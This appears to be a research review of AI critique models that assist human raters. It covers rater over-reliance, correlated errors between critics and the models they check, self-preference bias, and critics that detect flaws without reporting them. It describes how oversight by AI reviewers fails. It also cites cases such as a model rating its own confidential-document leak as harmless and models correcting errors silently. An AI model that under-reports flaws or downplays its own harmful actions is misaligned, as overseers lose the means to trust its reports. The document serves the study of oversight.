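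The critique came from ChatGPT 5.1, which listed strengths as well as weaknesses and gave no score, so it was milder than a critique that reports only flaws. The researchers suggest that the long, balanced list may have drawn people towards the middle of the scale. But they had picked the paper because its reviewers disagreed, and any new group of four would probably have disagreed less even without the critique. The original scores also came after the paper's authors had replied to the reviewers, a step the trial left out.

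All four readers found the task easier than writing a normal review. Two had opened the paper and two had relied on the critique alone. Three thought the method improved their work. The fourth, who had opened the paper, thought it made the work worse and worried that the critique might be biased. People are poor at telling whether help improves their judgement, since the pre-filled answers in the study by Shi and colleagues also made raters more confident.

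In a side experiment, ChatGPT rated the paper based on its own critique. It gave an 8 and found no problems with the critique, though it had found at least one problem with each of the four human reviews. The four people had read the same text and gave ratings in the middle of the scale. This is only an anecdote, with one paper and one model, but it is a reason to have someone or something other than a critique's source check it.

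### What carries over to critics

These experiments apply most clearly to false alarms from critique models. When the AI was wrong, it usually gave raters both a conclusion and an argument for it, and at DeepMind that combination did the most harm. A false alarm combines the two in the same way, as when a critic says that a line of code is insecure and explains why. A rater who doesn't know enough to refute the explanation is in much the same position as one who reads a fluent fact-check with the wrong verdict, except that the rater ends up rejecting something sound, whereas the fact-checkers might have accepted something false.

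When a critic misses a flaw, the rater has nothing to test. Of the forms of help in these studies, Gemini's pre-filled parts come closest to this. On the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater to answer. Raters were mostly reviewing, like the contractors who worked from CriticGPT's drafts, and people reviewing a completed form have little reason to think of questions that aren't on it.

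One advantage of a critique over the other kinds of help is that it gives raters reasons to doubt the answer. Raters have already read the answer and usually believe the model is competent, and the freelancers' research strengthened that belief even when it was mistaken. Similarly, in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who had read a case against the model's answer did better on the questions the model got wrong, though they had also read a case for the answer. Someone who reads only objections may become too harsh on sound answers, as the raters who preferred the reply without the movie perhaps did.

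The difference narrows when raters compare two answers, as they do in RLHF, because an objection to one is then an argument for the other. If a critic comments on both, the rater gets something like a debate in which each side only attacks the other. This could work well if the critic finds flaws equally well in both answers. But if it finds them more easily in one kind of answer, the comparison will tilt towards the other kind, whatever the rater's skill. When contractors chose between two programs, CriticGPT's comments on both brought no significant gain.

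For some tasks, a critique can fairly easily give only evidence and let the rater draw the conclusion. For the function that was meant to keep files inside "/safedir", the critic could show the path "/safedir_other/x" and the file that the function opens, without the words "insecure" and "severe". For a summary, it could show the source sentence next to the summary sentence. The evidence would then tend to expose a false alarm, because the path would not open anything or the two sentences would agree.

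Other flaws can't be shown with such evidence. If a scientific paper lacks a control group, or an essay ignores the best objection, the critic has to argue the point and the rater has to judge the argument. The DeepMind result also depended on word-for-word quotations from web pages, which came from outside the model. The AI still chose which quotations to show, and raters who see only its selection can't notice what it left out. None of these studies tested a critic that withholds its verdict, so whether the benefit would carry over to the new task is a guess.

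Shi and colleagues suggest having raters commit to a verdict before they see the AI's, and the 2024 code review experiment led to similar advice to show the automated review last. This would protect what raters find on their own and leave a record of their unassisted verdicts for comparison, but each answer would take longer to rate.

Without such a record, over-reliance on critics is easy to miss even in experiments that look successful. In the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, assisted raters found 45% of planted flaws and raters working alone found 27%, but the 45% combines summaries where the critic had pointed to the flaw with summaries where it hadn't. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the critic named the flaw in 40 of 100 summaries and raters accepted it in 32 of those. To reach 45, they must have found the flaw in 13 of the other 60, or about 22%. If unassisted raters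 would have found 27% of the flaws in those 60 summaries, the critic has made raters worse at catching the flaws it misses, even though it raised the total by 18 points.

Researchers can run a simple test of how wrong critiques affect raters. They plant flaws in some answers, have the critic comment on every answer, and sort the flawed answers by whether the critic named the flaw and the sound ones by whether it raised a false alarm. One group of raters then judges all the answers with the critiques, and another judges them without. Comparing the two groups on the answers the critic got wrong would show how often raters correct this critic's missed flaws and false alarms. A developer could then weigh those rates against the flaws the critic helps people find.

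## Shared errors when critic and answering model have a common origin

The results of such a test depend on where the flaws come from. Planted flaws can be used to measure a critic's general skill, but not whether it tends to miss the flaws that a model with the same origin makes on its own.

### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they always miss the same flaws, both miss 30% and the second checker adds nothing. For two checkers who each miss a share p, the general formula is

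P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. At ρ = 0.5, both miss the same 19.5%.

A critic meets a flaw only after the answering model has made it. If making a flaw counts as failing to catch it, the relevant figure is how often a critic misses a flaw given that a model of its own lineage made it. With equal miss rates, this is the joint rate divided by p:

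P(critic misses the flaw, given that the answering model made it) = p + ρ(1 − p)

At p = 0.3 this gives 30%, 65% and 100% for ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1. The critic's recall on planted flaws would be about 70% in all three cases, so a developer who measures only that recall can't tell the cases apart.

This difference affects the verdict. Suppose raters accept every flaw the critic names and find 27% of the flaws it misses, the rate at which unassisted raters found planted flaws in the summary experiment. Raters would then overlook 22 of 100 flaws at ρ = 0, 47 at ρ = 0.5 and 73 at ρ = 1. They would also overlook 73 with no critic.

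### Common causes

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, explain such correlations with a model from reliability engineering. Engineers who install a backup component estimate its beta factor, the share of its failures that have a common cause with failures of the main component. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the idea to an AI agent that audits another. They list what the two agents share, such as the model family, alignment data, tools and hosting, and assume that each shared part can make both agents miss a fault for the same reason. Let γ (gamma) be the chance that at least one shared part does so, and q the chance that an agent misses the fault when none does. Then

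p = γ + (1 − γ)q

P(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ)q²

With γ = 0.15 and q = 0.176, each agent misses 30% of faults and both miss 17.6%, which corresponds to ρ = 0.41. Half of each agent's misses have a common cause, so the beta factor is 0.5.

Adding more critics of the same lineage barely reduces the share of faults that every model misses. With k models in all, counting the answering model, that share is γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. It is 15.5% with two critics and 15.0% with nine, and it cannot fall below γ. A single critic that also misses 30% of faults, but whose misses are independent of the answering model's, would bring it down to 9%.

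The model shows how such a floor could arise but doesn't measure one, because Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the parameters themselves. They give a same-family auditor a beta factor of 0.9, which implies that it catches only about 10% of the faults the audited agent missed. The measurements below are much more favorable. The model also sets the correlation to zero when two agents share no parts, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Some problems are hard for everyone, so replacing the shared parts removes only some of the correlation. They cite Knight and Leveson's classic experiment, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than chance predicts.

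### What a panel of AI judges is worth

The same arithmetic gives the value of a panel. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their average vote is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At ρ = 0.5, no panel is worth more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On 1,000 items, all nine were wrong 51 times. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored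 71.8%.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible minority readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the common-cause model to Kohli's "two votes" and get a beta factor (the share of failures that have a common cause) of up to about 0.46, if each judge misses 10% of faults. Safety engineers expect 0.005 to 0.05 for electronics deliberately made diverse.

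Kohli's panel had members from different companies, so a common developer can't explain most of the correlation. The correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a task closer to RLHF, choosing the better of two answers, the gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger, at 0.11.

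Other panels show larger family effects. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges, some of them the same model with different prompts, checked labels for online shopping products. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and the whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their training seed correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Ten judges in that study were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

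In these studies, the correlation between models' errors is 0.2 to 0.4 for unrelated models and roughly 0.05 to 0.2 higher for models with a common origin. All of the studies measured verdicts, though, which are weak evidence of whether a critic names the right flaw.

### Which models make the same mistakes

The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. On a public leaderboard of 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On another public leaderboard, of 71 models, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected at random.

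Unlike ρ, this measure leaves out whether models fail on the same questions and compares only their answers when they do. That comparison may matter more for a critic, which has no reason to object to a wrong answer it would have given itself. If it would have given a different wrong answer, it will probably object, and though its explanation will be mistaken, the rater at least has a reason to check the answer.

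Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models predict agreement. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. On the smaller one, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than an average pair. So a developer that replaces its critic with an equally strong one from another company may remove only a small part of the overlap in errors.

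Company names can also be a poor guide to lineage. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more refined measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

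similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right 64% of the time and they will share a wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they instead agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

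Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, a bias related to models' preference for their own answers. The study doesn't establish what causes the similarity, and it covers only multiple-choice questions and models released by early 2025.

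Shi and colleagues report more recent figures from the study in which raters answered safety-related questions with and without AI help. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from different companies, had a correlation of 0.60 (φ, or phi, the same quantity as ρ for right-or-wrong data). The correlation between the errors of unassisted human panels and those of either model was 0.41. Always choosing the better of the two models' answers would give only 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78–79% for a human panel and one model. The researchers chose datasets on which AI models did badly, so the correlations may differ on easier work.

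### Models that review their own code

Multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of whether a model can see a flaw in something it wrote. *Broken by Default* (2026) tests this directly, using 89 AI-written programs that the theorem prover Z3 had proved to contain security vulnerabilities. The researchers asked each model to review the security of its own programs, and the models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable.

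This is close to the figure that matters for critics, and with a miss rate of 21%, the models flagged most of the vulnerable programs. But the request told them what kind of flaw to look for, and all the programs were vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Each model also reviewed only its own code, so the result doesn't show whether a model from another lineage would have caught the 19 that were missed.

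OpenAI has evidence from practice because the same underlying model writes and reviews code in Codex. The reviewer comments on 36% of the proposed changes that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% for human-written code, according to Trębacz and colleagues. They read this as a sign that the reviewer is about equally effective on both and that oversight "is not being meaningfully weakened".

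The seven-point gap is fairly small, but it reflects only the comments that the reviewer made. A shared blind spot would lead to missing comments, which the acceptance rate doesn't count. If the reviewer never commented on the flaws that Codex is prone to, developers might still accept the same share of its comments.

In a second experiment, Trębacz and colleagues measured recall by checking how many known issues the current reviewer found with different computing budgets. An earlier review model had raised these issues and people had confirmed them. The reviewer found more of them in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall fell faster on the Codex-written code as the budget shrank.

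One would expect that pattern if the reviewer shared some of the generator's blind spots, but an equally good explanation is that Codex may avoid the obvious bugs and leave subtler ones that any reviewer would need more time to find. Trębacz and colleagues suggest something like this when they mention that the two kinds of code may not be equally hard to verify. They also concede that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks, and that the two sets of code differ in other ways.

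The test set has another limit, which the paper acknowledges in part. It contains only issues that an AI reviewer raised and people then confirmed. If that reviewer came from the same lineage, which seems likely, the test set would be missing any flaw that the whole lineage overlooks.

### Tests that cross writer and reviewer

Researchers need at least two model lineages, each reviewing its own work and the other's, to distinguish shared blind spots from bugs that are hard for any reviewer to find. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 percentage points more of the flaws in B's work than B does. If A loses that lead on flaws its own lineage made, the common origin is probably causing it to miss some of them. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) calls for a controlled benchmark of this kind, with known defects and with reviewers that are the same as the writer, related to it or independent.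 The paper's own data come from public records of AI reviews on AI-written changes. These records identify products but rarely the underlying models, and nobody knows which defects the changes contained.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran a crossed test of verdicts instead of critiques, using 37 models and nine benchmarks that ranged from Sudoku to science questions. One model solved each problem, and another judged whether the solution was correct. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points.

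For the strongest reasoning models, the gain from verification was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when another model from its family checked it, and largest when the checker came from a different family. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own written solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

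Part of the advantage of checking across families may come from easier errors. A strong model's relatives are often strong too, while the other families in the study include weak solvers whose mistakes are probably easier to spot. Lu and colleagues offer another reason why checking within a family achieves little. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models checked their work while solving in 96% and 73% of their solutions, respectively, whereas older Llama and Qwen models did so in 1–2%. A critic from the Qwen3 family therefore has to find errors that Qwen3 already missed when it checked its own answer.

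In a smaller test, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running the code, and returned either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests then checked whether the returned program worked.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
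| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own failing programs, so a model can evidently repair much of its own work. Claude fixed five more of those programs than GPT-5.5 did, but each model fixed three of Claude's ten failing programs. This fits the idea that a reviewer is less effective when it shares an origin with the model it reviews, but the pattern rests on a handful of programs. The simpler explanation is that Claude was the better programmer and left only hard problems unsolved.

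The last column shows a clearer difference. Each reviewer broke a larger share of the other model's working programs than of its own (6% against 3% for Claude, and 12% against 7% for GPT-5.5). When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's code, the share of working programs fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. In one case it replaced a working method based on a sorted list with a different one that failed. If a critic of a different origin objects to correct work just because it would have done the work differently, raters will see more false alarms. The reviewers here wrote programs instead of critiques, and they could not comment without submitting code. Some of their fixes may be lucky second attempts.

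*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the test closest to a critic's job. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. New sessions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models listed the errors they could find. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64.

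However, GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models also tended to miss the same errors, with a correlation of about 0.31. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65, whereas independent reviewers with the same miss rates would both have missed about 54.

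Claude did better than the other models on code and worse on documents, which may mean that familiarity with a model family's programming habits helps a reviewer. But Claude planted these errors deliberately, so the experiment can't measure whether Claude as a reviewer misses the errors it makes without noticing. Song also matched findings to errors automatically, partly by Korean keywords, although many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the matching may have undercounted what Claude found.

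### Whether critics keep up with the answers

There is reason for optimism even if critics continue to share an origin with the models they criticise. As a model improves, its answers contain fewer obvious flaws, but its critiques improve too. Saunders and colleagues measured both effects in 2022 with five models of different capability, each of which criticised its own summaries. The share of summaries in which raters found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the best. The remaining flaws were also harder to criticise. Yet the share of flawed summaries for which the model wrote a helpful critique still rose with scale, so critiquing improved faster than the answers became harder to critique.

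Four artificial tasks with automatic scoring, such as adding six-digit numbers or alphabetizing words, gave similar but less consistent results. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental, and they didn't know whether it would survive reinforcement learning. Their models had learned by imitation, whereas almost every model now in use has also had reinforcement learning.

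The main result also depends on human judgments of whether a summary had a flaw and whether a critique was helpful. If the model and the raters both overlook a flaw, the summary counts as sound. Better self-critique on flaws that people can recognise is encouraging for critics that assist raters, but the result does not cover flaws that both the model and the raters miss.

Another reason for optimism is that refuting an answer can take less work than producing it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct code change often requires a broad search, while disproving one needs only a few well-chosen checks. A reviewer from the same lineage could therefore look much harder than the generator did. For example, the generator might consider the usual paths when writing the "/safedir" function, while the reviewer could devote all its effort to trying to escape the folder.

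Verification helps when the model could recognise the flaw if it looked, and much less when it lacks the knowledge. Lu and colleagues' results fit this. Verification gave the largest gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where a verifier can check each step or constraint. The gains were smaller on questions of fact or specialist knowledge, because checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it.

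### A critic from another lineage

The obvious remedy is to take the critic from a different developer. Whether this helps depends on how much skill the developer gives up for a lower correlation. When the two models' miss rates differ, the joint formula becomes

P(both miss) = p_A p_C + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_C(1 − p_C))

where p_A belongs to the answering model and p_C to the critic. Suppose the answering model has a miss rate of 30%, and take the correlations from *SynthAVE*, 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. A same-family critic that also misses 30% of flaws in general would miss about 67% of those the answering model made. An equally good critic from another family would miss 54%. But if the outside critic misses 42% of flaws in general, it too misses about 67%, and the advantage is gone. The calculation borrows its correlations from product labelling, so only the shape of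 the trade-off is likely to carry over.

The experiments support this. Claude's reviews improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's programs worse. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than a Claude session that reviewed its own work. The developer of the strongest model will struggle to find an outside critic that is good enough, and may not want to send an unreleased model's answers to a rival.

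A critic with a different origin from the answering model also makes mistakes that a related critic wouldn't. Song used keywords to classify 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms as products of gaps in those models' knowledge. In 136 of the 187, the reviewing model wrote that a feature or tool specific to Claude did not exist. A rater who has never heard of the feature could easily believe that claim.

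A developer can show raters critiques from both lineages. The outside critic then covers some of what the in-house critic misses, and if it is weaker, the developer loses less than it would by relying on it alone. However, raters get a longer list with more false alarms, and the developer has to check that the two lineages are different. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose treating undisclosed lineage as shared, and the near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra are a reason to do so.

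Their highest grade of independence requires that no learned component be shared. For the most important checks, they want a mechanical test that anyone can rerun, alongside models from several vendors. Such a test is often possible for code, since a test that opens "/safedir_other/x" doesn't inherit a blind spot from any model, although whoever writes the test may have one. No such test exists for an essay or legal advice.

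For those tasks the most independent checker available is usually the rater, whose errors had the lowest correlation with the models' errors in the study by Shi and colleagues. AI help seems to reduce that independence. Based on the study's published accuracy figures for all 3,957 questions, the errors of unassisted panels had a correlation of about 0.39 with Sonnet's and about 0.41 with Gemini's. The correlation with Sonnet was about 0.62 for panels that saw its candidate answers, and the correlation with Gemini was about 0.68 for panels that worked from its pre-filled parts. This is the same effect as the fall in the correction rate, measured differently. The help was not a critique, but if critiques have a similar effect, the errors of raters with AI help may correlate with the model's about as strongly as Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlate with each other.

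## Flaws a critic can detect but does not report

When a critique leaves out a flaw, the rater can't tell whether the critic missed it or detected it and didn't mention it. If the critic missed the flaw because it shares a blind spot with the answering model, the developer needs a checker that makes different mistakes. If the critic detected the flaw, the information is already inside the model, and the developer needs a way to get it to the rater.

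Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a critic reads 100 flawed answers. When asked for a yes or no, it marks 80 as flawed, but its critiques name the flaw in only 60 of those. Better reporting would be enough for the 20 flaws it detected but didn't name. A critic from another lineage might find some of the 20 it didn't detect.

### Judging an answer and explaining the judgement

Saunders and colleagues looked for this gap in 2022, using models that they had trained both to judge summaries and to criticise them. A yes-or-no judgement and a written critique are hard to compare directly, so the researchers used each of them to choose between two answers and compared the results:

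1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. For the judgement, the researchers take the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
3. For the critique, the model criticises both answers, and a person rates whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The researchers take the answer with the less serious critique.
4. People compare each chosen answer with one that the researchers took from the model without any selection.

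An unselected answer wins 50% of such comparisons by definition. A perfect selector wins only 75%, because half the time it picks the same answer that it is up against, which counts as half a win. A selector that picks the better answer with probability *a* wins

0.25 + 0.5*a*

of the comparisons. If the model's judgements picked the better answer 80% of the time and its critiques did so 70% of the time, the win rates would be 65% and 60%, a gap of 5 points.

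The gap was positive on summaries, meaning the model's yes-or-no judgements led to better answers than its critiques did. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their judgement improved too, so the gap stayed about the same size. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into critiques.

The method favours the critiques, since a person checks each of them and nobody checks the yes-or-no judgements. When the person saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, their choices improved but still seemed to fall short of the model's own judgement.

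The researchers got a similar result on the pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries, where they knew which was which. The model's flaw score distinguished the two better than the helpfulness score of its best critique. Sampling more critiques improved the helpfulness score's performance at first, but it levelled off below that of the flaw score. The helpfulness score may favour nitpicks over severe flaws, though, so part of this difference may come from how the researchers ranked the critiques.

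It is hard to know what a flaw score refers to. In one of the paper's randomly chosen samples, a summary explains why Mike Pompeo wanted a more limited view of human rights, and the model gives a 51% chance that the summary contains a flaw. All five of the model's distinct critiques are about the word "principals", which should be "principles". If the 51% came from the spelling mistake, the critiques reported everything the model had detected. If it came from something in the account of Pompeo's reasons, a rater who relied on the critiques would have fixed the spelling and missed the flaw the model had detected.

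A judgement can also be right for reasons that would be useless in a critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise a particular contractor's writing style, guess that people often find fault with that contractor's answers, and so predict a flaw without having found one.

The researchers also measured the gap on artificial tasks, using an automatic checker instead of a human one. The gap was positive for a logic puzzle in which the model has to satisfy a list of conditions, but negative for adding six-digit numbers, alphabetising words and answering reading questions. They suspect the negative results come from the checker, which lets the model gain from critiques it has little confidence in. They expect the gap to be more difficult to close on harder and more realistic tasks.

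Critiques could also do better than judgements in one case. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that no human knows about. Human labels can't teach a model to mark code that contains it as flawed, but a critique might still describe the vulnerability, and a person could then confirm it.

Later critics were also trained with reinforcement learning. This could have narrowed the gap between the flaws they detect and the flaws they report, by rewarding them for naming planted bugs, or widened it, by rewarding critiques that raters find easy to believe. Some of the gap is intentional, because a developer who sets a critic to favour precision makes it leave out flaws it rates as possible but unlikely.

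One way to pass on more of what the critic detects is to show raters the flaw score alongside the critiques. Raters who saw a high score next to trivial critiques would have a reason to keep looking. But the score wouldn't identify a specific flaw for them to check, and if it were wrongly high, they would search for a flaw that isn't there.

### Later signs of detection without a report

More recent studies have found related effects, though they did not repeat the 2022 comparison. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick up a signal that the model's answer was wrong. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the model's yes-or-no verdict on its own answer, but only 0.60 with the confidence the model stated in words. The internal activity also showed whether the model had the knowledge to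 give a better answer, which none of its outputs reflected. A confidence level is not a critique, but as in 2022, the model's yes-or-no judgement contained more of the error signal than what it wrote.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can also correct a mistake without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into the written working. The models sometimes still reached the right answer, though nothing in the text showed that they had detected or corrected the error. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies this silent recovery, and they could control how well the models detected errors by strengthening or weakening it. This makes it unlikely that the models reached the right answers by luck.

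The same thing happens when models use outside tools. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) inserted errors into models' earlier steps and tested how the models responded. Models struggled most when the earlier step used the wrong tool with correct inputs, so no error message appeared. In these cases, the most common failures were ignoring the error and correcting it without comment. A silent correction shows that the model detected something, but a model that ignored an error may have either missed it or detected it and not acted on it.

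None of these models was asked to write a critique for a rater, and asking them directly for flaws would probably bring out some that they didn't mention. But the results suggest a simple check. A developer could ask the critic for a corrected answer as well as a critique, then look for changes that the critique doesn't explain. Each unexplained change might correct a flaw that the critic detected but didn't report, or it might just be a rewording.

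### Ratings of a model's own earlier turn

How readily a model finds fault also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In one experiment, models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for problems from real software projects and then rated how correct the patches were. The projects' tests showed which patches worked.

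Khullar and colleagues presented each patch in different ways. In the baseline, it appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, with no author named. In another version, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the last, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. Models tended to rate the same work as more correct, or less risky, when it appeared as their own output, which the researchers call self-attribution bias.

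The damage was measured with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. The baseline AUROC was 0.99, so about 1 pair in 100 was in the wrong order. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's earlier turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply, which means about 8 and 11 pairs in 100 were in the wrong order. Most of the loss came from failing patches, whose ratings rose much more than those of passing patches.

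These figures describe one rating model, not an average of all ten, and the paper is inconsistent about which one. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the researchers saw it in every model, though not in every setting. The effect can also be extreme. In a simulation where a model with access to company email leaks confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 when the leak was in its own turn.

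Simply telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference. The average risk ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help either.

The bias was strongest when the model had written the work itself. When the researchers put another model's patches into the rating model's turn, AUROC stayed at 0.99. Developers often test a rating model on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote, so the results can mislead them. A test with planted flaws could mislead them in the same way, because an answer that a person has altered is no longer entirely the model's own.

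Khullar and colleagues found that moving the work into a new conversation largely avoids the problem. Developers may still be tempted to use a follow-up question in the same conversation, which is easier to set up and costs less because the model can reuse earlier computation.

### Preference for familiar text

Starting a new conversation can't remove a bias that comes from the text itself. Khullar and colleagues summarise earlier research on self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own writing. That research found that GPT-4 can recognise its own text, and that this ability is linked to preferring it. Later work traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, as their own text usually is.

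A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from quality. According to Khullar and colleagues' summary, self-preference caused the most errors when the judging model was itself wrong.

Where no answer key exists, human ratings can stand in for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people rate 5,364 answers from nine models, and had the same models rate them too. In simplified form, they modelled each AI judge's score as

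score = constant + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

so that γ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. In their illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and judges from the GPT and Claude families favoured answers from other models in their own family. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and the smallest Llama model was harsher on its own answers than on others. The self-preference was about 0.02, which is enough to change a ranking because it is comparable to the difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For these two judges, it was larger on logical correctness, which is what a critic mainly has to check,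 than on most other qualities.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated family preference by ensuring that no judge rated its own text. Judges from four open-weight families compared pairs of answers from those families. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting half a win when the judge changed its choice after the two answers swapped places.

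| Who wrote the answers | Share won with a judge from the same family | Average share won with the other three judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did better with its own judge, by 6.7 points on average. Comparing a single judge's scores across families can hide this advantage. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and other families' answers an average of 50.1%, but Yi's answers were the weakest, and the other judges gave them only 42.1%.

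Familiarity seems to account for much of the judges' preference for text from related models. On average, they gave each word or word fragment in that text about twice the probability they gave those in other text. Adjusting for this difference cut the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. The judges were also older models and erratic, picking the first answer 78% of the time.

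*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to child-safety risks, used newer models as judges: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. After allowing for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, the judges were modestly less likely to mark a response as unacceptable when it came from a model in their own family. Deciding whether a response has a serious fault is closer to a critic's job than choosing a favourite response.

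Models' preference for their own work may disappear when a flaw is easy to verify. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write drafts that broke an explicit instruction. An automatic checker confirmed both the fault and a correction, and each model then accepted or rejected the correction. The models showed little sign of resisting valid corrections to their own work.

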